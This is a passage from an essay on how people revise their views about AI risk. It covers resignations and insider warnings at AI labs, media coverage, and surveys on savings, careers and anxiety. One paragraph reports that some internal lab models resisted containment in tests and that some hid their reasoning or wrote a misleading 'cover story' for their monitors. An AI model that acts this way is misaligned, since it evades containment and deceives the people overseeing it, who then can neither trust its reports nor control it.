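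Young wrote the list in half an hour and used the word "vibes" for his figures, so the factor of five deserves little weight. But he reports no new values, still calls AI probably a very serious issue, and invites readers to tell him where he is wrong. One of his reasons was that people's forecasts for human-level AI seemed to be moving later. If they moved earlier again, he would have a reason to worry more, and he could see it without changing how he thinks.

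Others have re-examined their views and remained sceptical. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin admits she seriously underrated the AI industry. For example, she hadn't expected industrial robots to be trained with AI. She still doubts that current models have the agency needed to protect themselves or gather resources reliably. She also expects inventions to require experiments, because papers and manuals don't contain enough of the relevant information. She could change her mind about what the industry can do without giving up her reasons for doubting the danger, because these are separate questions.

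### Warnings from inside the companies

The best-known recent account comes from Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he gave up his shares by leaving, so he is less likely to have spoken out for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

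In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls Coxon's claim preposterous and blames the people around him. Colleagues who share the same fears may well reinforce them in one another. But Hamiel can't treat the claim's supposed absurdity as evidence that Coxon's judgement has failed, and then dismiss the claim because of that failure. Miguel would have made the same mistake if he had used his atheism to discredit Catherine.

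Coxon's resignation also shows that dramatic stories reach more people. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Young's post about becoming less worried had five comments soon after he published it, including one of his own. Newspapers have little to report when someone keeps his job and quietly changes his estimate of the risk from 5 per cent to 1, or from 1 to 5. People who learn about changes of mind from the news will therefore think they are more dramatic than they usually are. They will also hear mainly from converts who haven't changed their minds back.

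In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

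These employees have evidence that readers of published arguments lack. Unlike a sense of presence in prayer, this evidence consists largely of test results, which people could understand without becoming Anthropic employees, and the companies could let outside evaluators repeat the tests. The report does not give the number of worried employees or describe what they believed a year earlier, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

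Some of the employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An employee could make this complaint about the executives' values even if her own had not changed.

### Savings, studies and children

Nate Soares, who spoke at the Harvard event, doesn't save for retirement. In October, TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) presented this as a response to the danger that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) adds that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for ten years, so he didn't make this decision because of anything AI did in 2026.

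Most people who worry about AI have much lower estimates than Soares. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether to invest in a pension at all, and points out that the odds of survival are still almost 90 per cent. On the teacher's figures, a dollar saved at a 10 per cent risk is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so she should keep saving unless the risk is above a third. If she stops at 10 per cent, either her values have changed or she is acting on a mood.

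*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* warns that people are very receptive to the idea that the end is near, and compares fear of AI to the feeling among some young people that climate change makes it pointless to have children. This is good advice for someone whose plans have changed more than her credence would justify, but it doesn't help anyone decide what their credence should be.

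Surveys show that many people are changing their plans because of AI, but mostly because they are worried about jobs rather than extinction. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) describes an August survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) reports a similar reaction among parents. A mother who saves less for college because she expects a degree to be worth less still wants her child to have a good life.

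The evidence on mental health has the same limitation. About one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, according to Thriveworks' *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI* (2026), but people can be anxious about AI for many reasons, and Thriveworks sells therapy. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses such fears with clients, including some outside the technology industry. Therapists see people distressed enough to seek help, so they can't tell from their clients how common the distress is. Anxiety also doesn't show that someone's values have changed, since people usually become anxious about things they already care about.

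In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped abruptly in the street when she read warnings on her phone that AI could cause human extinction. She had just taken her children to school. She already loved them, so she didn't need new values to be frightened for them. Someone still deciding whether to have a child is in a harder position. She can consider how much a 10 per cent risk of an early death should count against a life, but if Paul is right, she can't know beforehand what it would be like to love the child who faced that risk.
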